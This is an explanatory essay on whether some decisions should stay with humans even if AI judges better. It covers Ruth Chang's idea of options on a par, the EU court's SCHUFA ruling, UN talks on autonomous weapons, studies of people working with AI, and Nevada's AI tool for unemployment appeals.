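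### Options on a par

The last column is based on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that some choices have no best answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. Kozlovski illustrates this with a choice between working as an accountant, which pays better, and as a musician, which is more satisfying.

1. Neither job seems better overall.
2. The accounting firm offers another $500 a year, which makes its job better than it was.
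3. If the two original jobs had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better choice.
4. But $500 doesn't make accounting better than music.
5. So the original jobs were not equal either.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls such options "on a par": we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls a choice between them a hard choice and distinguishes it from a choice under uncertainty. If we can't tell which option is better, we may flip a coin, but in a hard choice this is never permissible on the options' merits alone. On Kozlovski's account, we have to commit to one of them instead. Someone who commits to music becomes a person who puts art before security, and that gives them a reason to choose music that they didn't have before. If an algorithm chose for them, they would lose the chance to shape who they are.

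Chang would let machines make decisions, but would build them to recognise hard choices, as a way of bringing humans in. The line would run between individual cases, not between kinds of decision. For example, a program might set 95 out of 100 criminal sentences and refer the other five to a judge. Some technologists have called for a "red line" that limits machines to assisting people, but Chang doubts that any government could enforce one, and points out that banks' algorithms have decided on mortgages for years.

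This proposal largely escapes the cost objection, as does Posner's wish to keep humans for the close calls, because the judge can't pick the worse option when neither is better. Danaher's point about the burden of tragic choices still counts against the proposal.

It is less clear who should make the commitment. The musician is shaping her own life, but a judge who chooses prison over a community order is shaping someone else's. Kozlovski extends the idea to societies, which have to choose between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. But a society can commit once, as it does when it writes a priority rule for organs, and let a program apply the rule. Parity is therefore a good reason for people to write the rule, but a weaker reason for them to decide each case.

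A line drawn at parity would also leave out some grave decisions. When a patient has left clear instructions to stop treatment, withdrawing life support may be sad without being a hard choice in Chang's sense. The line would also include some choices that matter little, such as whether a council should name a street after a poet or a footballer.

Critics can also question whether parity exists. The argument about the pay rise may not distinguish parity from ignorance, because if we didn't know which job was better, another $500 would leave us just as unsure. This matters a good deal if AI judges better than we do, because where a human judge finds two sentences on a par, an AI might see that one is slightly fairer.

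### Decisions made of parts

All these criteria assume that we can point to the moment of decision, but often we can't. Suppose a parole board receives 10,000 petitions a year and has time for 500. A program ranks the files, and the board hears the top 500. Humans grant every parole, but the program has turned away 9,500 prisoners without anyone calling it a refusal.

Giving the board time to hear everyone wouldn't necessarily help. Each file might open with a risk score, followed by the incidents that a search tool selected as relevant and a form with "refuse" already ticked. A board member who signs the form has legally made the decision, but the score, the search and the default may have left very little to decide. The same can happen with weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. Soldiers chose to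 fire, but the system had misidentified the plane as a missile.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the problem in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions.

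The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that treating only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in the law, because the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which would not know how the agency had calculated it.

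Under the ruling, what determined a refusal matters more than who signed it. This is an improvement, and courts can measure it. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off score and 5 of every 100 above it, the score determines the outcome. If the figures are 60 and 30, the score is one consideration among several. But the ruling doesn't set a numerical threshold, so courts will have to decide what counts as "strongly".

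Strong influence can't be enough by itself, either. A doctor may follow a blood test nearly every time without handing any moral decision to the laboratory, because the test establishes a fact and everyone agrees how to act on it. A credit score is also an estimate of fact, but choosing the cut-off is a moral decision, as it is in bail decisions. A rule that reserves lending decisions for humans would have to cover the choice of cut-off as well as the final approval of each loan.

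Critics will point out that a legislature reserving prison sentences for judges would also have to consider who wrote the risk score, who set its threshold, and perhaps who designed the search engine that finds the precedents. Reserving only the last step may not preserve any human moral judgment, but courts would have to go back to paper if every step were reserved.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

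Diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to write a line of this kind into law under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

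Much of the argument over the definition was about splitting a decision into steps. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* mentions a concern that adding "identify" to "select and engage" would narrow the definition, presumably because it might not cover a weapon if something else did the identifying. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not have covered AI systems that suggest targets to soldiers, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final wording probably doesn't cover them either, since a human still intervenes. Those soldiers are in much the same position as SCHUFA's lenders, but the weapons talks have not produced a "draws strongly" test.

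The definition may also cover too much. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final version requires only that the parts operate together. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, thinks it could therefore cover individual sensors and computers in a military network just because they can contribute to an attack.

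The missile-defence system is a good test of the definition. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, the group's chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A gun built to shoot down missiles is therefore covered if it could also shoot down a plane with people in it. The chair also said a system is covered if people specify only a class of targets and the system picks the individual ones, which is how missile defence works.

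But the definition doesn't forbid anything. The report rules out weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and says that compliance requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed this but complained that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the text. The final version omits references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

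The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives a detailed account of what human control would involve, although the group later reworded it. States should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
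- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.

An officer could meet these conditions by switching on a missile-defence system for two hours, within ten kilometres of a ship, with a limit of 20 interceptors. Nobody would approve each shot. "Human control" here means that people set the limits in advance, which is a much weaker requirement than reserving each decision to fire for humans.

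Some governments read even this narrowly. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye put on record that the words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes. If each state decides, every government can agree to the principle and still put the line wherever it likes.

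The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They work by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave the experts two more years, through 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

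The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a much clearer line. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers would be off limits, because it might be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would allow missile defence and forbid a drone that hunts individual soldiers, and many people would want the line to fall there.

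It also shows that a line can be fairly sharp and have a reason behind it, though the reason isn't quite the one in the title of ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post calling for the same ban. The proposed rule depends on what the weapon targets, not on who dies. It would let a machine choose to destroy a crewed warship, or a tank with four people inside, but not to shoot one soldier standing next to the tank.

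In the working paper, the ICRC defends its rule mostly by pointing to likely mistakes and misuse. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon that targets people would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. That is a strong argument about the weapons armies could build today, but it would not apply to a weapon that recognised surrender better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier does. The ICRC's other worry, that police forces, armed groups or terrorists would get hold of such weapons, would remain and might grow as the weapons improved.

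### No sharp line, or no line at all?

Suppose nobody ever writes a sharper rule than the diplomats have. Critics sometimes conclude that no line is justified, but this doesn't follow.

Their argument can proceed by small steps. If a program may impose a fine of £70, it may surely impose one of £71, and then £72. Eventually it may impose ruinous fines, then a day in jail, then 20 years, and no single step seems important enough to justify stopping. But the same steps work in reverse. If only a judge may impose 20 years, then only a judge may impose 20 years less a day, and eventually only a judge may fine someone for overstaying at a meter. The argument would show both that programs may decide everything and that they may decide nothing, so something must be wrong with it. Few philosophers have accepted the similar argument that there are no heaps of sand, though they have disagreed since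 antiquity about exactly where such arguments go wrong.

A defender can therefore admit that some cases are unclear and still insist that 20 years in prison falls on one side of the line and the parking fine on the other.

This deals with only part of the complaint, because vagueness means not knowing where to stop on a scale. "Tall" is vague, but everyone agrees that it depends on height. With reserved decisions, people also disagree about which scale to use. For example, the stakes in emergency braking are plainly high, yet most people want the machine to do it.

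Legal thresholds offer defenders more help. The law sets the voting age at 18 because maturity tends to come with age, and because letting officials test each voter would invite abuse. Registrars in the American South, for example, used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A voting age of 17 or 19 might have worked as well. A legislature could likewise say that only a judge may impose more than 30 days in jail, and it wouldn't have to prove that the thirty-first day is morally different from the thirtieth.

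Critics accept this but point out that the voting age depends on something relevant to voting. A rule that only people over five feet tall may vote would be just as precise, but its precision would not justify it. Thresholds also change when the reasons for them change. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because the army was drafting men who were too young to vote.

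The comparison is a problem for anyone who would reserve decisions "even if AI judges better". Age is a rough stand-in for good judgement. If being human is also a stand-in for good judgement, the rule has no purpose once machines judge better. So the 30-day limit has to rest on something else, such as the authority to imprison people or the chance to face someone who will answer for the sentence. Those reasons can support a threshold, because they matter more as sentences get longer. But the defender first has to win the argument about authority or answerability without relying on the threshold.

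Another reason to want a fixed rule is that people under pressure make bad exceptions. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies in wartime can both recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom. A ban on machines that target people would have the same advantage over a rule that allowed them when appropriate.

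Suppose that commanders ask 100 times during a war to let a weapon choose human targets. In each of 20 cases, the weapon would save ten civilians, and in each of the other 80 it would kill five more civilians than soldiers would. Calm, well-informed officials would approve only the 20 and save 200 civilians. Officials who are losing a war might approve the 20 and also 50 of the others, which would kill an additional 250 civilians. A flat ban would then be better by 50 lives, even though it forbids 20 uses that would have saved people. The ban is worth having if officials would approve more than 40 of the 80 bad requests.

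The result depends on how often the machine would do better. If the weapon saved lives in 60 cases and lost them in only 40, officials who approved every request would still save 400 people overall, and the ban would lead to 400 more deaths. Defenders who assume that AI has better judgment have in mind something closer to this second scenario.

The argument also supports fixed rules in general, including rules that take decisions away from humans. A law could require courts to follow the bail program in every case, and it would resist pressure just as well when newspapers demanded harsher treatment after a notorious crime. To justify a rule that reserves decisions for humans, a defender has to show that the pressure comes mainly from those who want to automate, such as treasuries that want cheaper courts or armies that want to fire first. This is plausible for weapons, since no army wants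 to be slower than its enemy, but in bail cases the pressure on an elected judge is mostly to jail people.

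## Does a human final say avoid the costs?

Under many laws, a program recommends a decision and a human makes it, which is meant to avoid a choice between judges and programs. This seems to combine the program's accuracy with human judgement, and most participants in Bigman and Gray's surgery study preferred it.

Critics reply that the rule reserves the decision for humans in name only if the human nearly always agrees with the machine, and that it again leads to avoidable mistakes if the human often overrules a machine that judges better.

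A human could avoid the dilemma by overruling the machine rarely and only when it is wrong, but this gets harder as machines improve. Suppose a machine gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. Each override either fixes a mistake or creates one, so the human does more good than harm only if more than half of the overrides fix mistakes. Someone who overruled ten decisions at random would typically fix one and spoil nine, leaving 82 right. To break even, they would have to be five times better than chance at spotting the machine's mistakes. If the machine got 99 out of 100 right, they would have to be 50 times better. Some people can do this, but they were a small minority of the bail judges described earlier.

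### Experiments on people working with AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

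That average combines two kinds of task with very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Two tasks that one group of researchers studied using the same design illustrate the difference.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person deciding with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
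| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to trust the AI. A human final say therefore works best while people still judge better than machines. Someone who wants to keep it "even if AI judges better" is defending it where it works worst.

The hotel reviews also show that critics can overstate the loss from giving people the final say. Out of 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would get 180 more right than people alone. People with the final say would keep 140 of those and lose 40. If courts or hospitals had similar results, requiring a human final say would do much less harm than banning the AI.

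The pattern has continued with language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a review that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 review. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. That loss is larger than in the 2024 review, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

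AI agents found the studies and extracted the figures for the new review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review included only peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than the best of 2026. If today's models are further ahead of people, the 2024 results suggest that human overrides will now do more harm.

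Both reviews may slightly overstate the loss, because they pick the better performer based on the results, while a court would have to pick in advance. They also cover only tasks that researchers could score, so they can't show whether a human improves a decision with no agreed right answer, such as the length of a prison sentence.

### Can people do the job that laws give them?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

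One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. London police checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Catching an algorithm's mistakes is also harder than it looks, since governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff who are asked to check them.

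Green finds a contradiction in how courts describe the judge's role in using algorithmic scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But showing a judge the score is pointless if it may never change the sentence.

Green also thinks that human oversight gives governments false confidence in bad algorithms, and that officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they wouldn't trust to decide without frequent overrides. This goes too far as a general rule, since the program that classified birds was worse than people but still helped them reach 90%. Green's proposal leaves room for such cases. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned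 oversight works, and win public approval. Critics of human oversight can use Green's evidence, but Green doesn't want governments to leave decisions to machines alone.

Colorado has a different remedy for nominal review. Under hiring rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, the state will presume that an AI score influenced a decision if the employer looked at the score before deciding. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, an employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree. This should discourage employers from treating a recruiter's signature as proof of review, but a recruiter can spend an hour on a file and still overrule the score for bad reasons.

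### Nevada's unemployment appeals

People who are refused unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a ruling. In 2023, after the pandemic, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting, and the state's employment department asked Google for help. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the process they designed, in which the hearing takes place over Zoom, an AI tool compares the transcript with earlier cases and the law and recommends a decision, and a referee checks that decision.

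In 2024, Nevada officials expected some rulings to take five minutes to write instead of several hours, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that the state would save that much time only if the review was "very cursory".

The launch was then delayed. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, though the department says it has fixed both faults. The department claimed in an award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that decisions were up to 75% faster. But in March 2026 it was still preparing to use the tool within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. By then the backlog that had prompted the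 project had subsided.

The saving appears smaller in the department's later figures. The tool takes five minutes to draft a ruling and a human takes another 10 to 30 minutes to review it, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A three-hour case would therefore be much quicker, but a ten-minute case would take longer. The savings come from complicated cases, where half an hour of review is least likely to be enough.

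Google's contract requires 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. If the tool only just met that standard, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. A referee who caught 60 of them would sign 40 wrong rulings. That might still be an improvement, depending on how many mistakes referees made without the tool.

A referee's signature also has legal force. A Nevada court can't replace a referee's findings of fact with its own, so if the tool invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, a judge may be unable to correct the error. A careless human review can in this way leave the claimant worse off than no review.

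The tool was in use by September 2026. State Senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who were refused benefits and couldn't reach a human during their appeal (Nevada Current, *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI*, 2026). Nobody had reviewed how often the tool had failed or how often referees had wrongly deferred to it. Senator Dina Neal wants an audit and has proposed a bill for the session that begins in February 2027.

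Without such a review, nobody can tell whether Nevada's referees are approving drafts too readily or overruling good ones. The state could find out by recording how often they change a draft and having a second referee, who hasn't seen the draft, decide a sample of the same appeals.

### Who gets the blame, and who gets a human

Defenders of human decisions want somebody to be accountable for each one. Giving a person the final say identifies somebody to hold accountable, but that person may have had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. A newspaper column about Elish's idea, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in the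 Uber car that killed a pedestrian.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated more carefully but thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had put the system into use.

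Even a very careful reviewer will sometimes miss an error. Suppose a referee reviews 20 drafts a day, one draft in ten is wrong, and the referee catches nine out of ten of the errors. About one wrong ruling a week, or some 50 a year, will still go out with the referee's signature. If one of them causes a scandal, the department can truthfully say that a human approved it. A claimant would get a better answer from whoever bought the tool and set the referee's workload, since that person could have prevented most of those wrong rulings.

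A different unfairness affects the people being judged. Lévesque, in *Analog Privilege*, describes how elites avoid automated systems and get personal treatment from humans. Well-off litigants hire lawyers while others make do with legal software, and prominent social media users get a human to review posts that a program would delete. Lévesque also quotes a parent's complaint that child-welfare algorithms flag poor families who use public insurance for mental health care but have no data on families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions.

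Paying for a human decision can be a privilege even if AI judges better, because a human can make an exception, and people with money and confidence are better placed to ask for one. Less accurate decisions can still be worth paying for if the mistakes tend to favour whoever is paying.

Offering everyone a human review on request could still lead to unequal outcomes. Suppose a program wrongly refuses benefits to 100 well-off people and 100 poor people. Sixty of the well-off appeal, but only 20 of the poor do, because the others don't know how or can't wait. If a human reviewer corrects nine out of ten of the appealed mistakes, 46 well-off people and 82 poor people are left without benefits. The program made the same number of mistakes in both groups, but the human review made the outcome unequal. Both groups are still better off than they would be without it, so the remedy is to review more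 cases, perhaps by checking a random sample of refusals without waiting for an appeal.

### Other ways to divide the work

A final say puts the human at the end of the process. People could instead write the rule, hear appeals, or make the decision first and let a machine check it.

| Arrangement | Does a person consider each case? | Who answers for a mistake? | Main cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
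| Machine recommends, human has the final say | perhaps briefly | whoever signed | bad overrides and careless approvals |
| Humans set the objectives, machine applies them | no | whoever approved the rule | bad rules that last for years |
| Machine decides, human hears appeals | only if someone appeals | the reviewer, for appeals | mistakes that nobody contests |
| Human decides, machine flags outliers | yes | the human | mistakes that survive the flag, and staff time |

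**Humans set the objectives.** This preserves self-government because a community still chooses its own priorities, and it prevents bad overrides because nobody overrules the machine case by case. Some evidence supports dividing work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies can't show that the split was the cause. Green's public approval process would suit this arrangement, as would Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision. But no person gives the defendant or patient any attention, and nobody can show mercy beyond what the rule allows. A bad rule can also last a long time, as Britain's liver formula did.

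**Machines decide, with a right of appeal.** A person who objects can still be heard by someone with the power to change the result. This preserves some recognition and some room for mercy, with far fewer of the drawbacks of having humans decide every case. Green objects that the burden of appealing falls on people whom a decision has already harmed, and that reviewers who are bad at judging algorithms will often correct the wrong cases. The safeguard can also weaken, as it did in Nevada, where referees heard appeals from earlier refusals and the state brought a machine into that stage too. A law that relies on appeals would have to require that a human hear them without a draft ruling available.

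**Humans decide, and machines flag outliers.** A judge would decide before seeing the machine's decision, and the program would flag any case where the two differed sharply. This arrangement keeps the most of what defenders value, including a judge who has considered the whole case and can answer for the result. Deciding first should also reduce automation bias. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better after committing to a preliminary answer.

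Suppose a judge makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a program makes 50 on the same cases, and they are never wrong about the same case. They will disagree about 200 cases. If the judge reviews those, corrects 90 mistakes and wrongly changes ten good decisions, 70 mistakes remain. That is 80 fewer than the judge would make alone, but 20 more than the program would. In practice they would share some mistakes, and a review of their disagreements would miss those.

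This arrangement saves no time, because the judge has to decide every case in full and some twice, so it would not help a state with 40,000 appeals waiting. It could also discourage mercy if judges found it easier to change a flagged sentence than to defend it. A court could reduce that pressure by letting the judge keep the sentence after writing down a reason, such as the burglar's dying parent, and by never counting flags against a judge's record.
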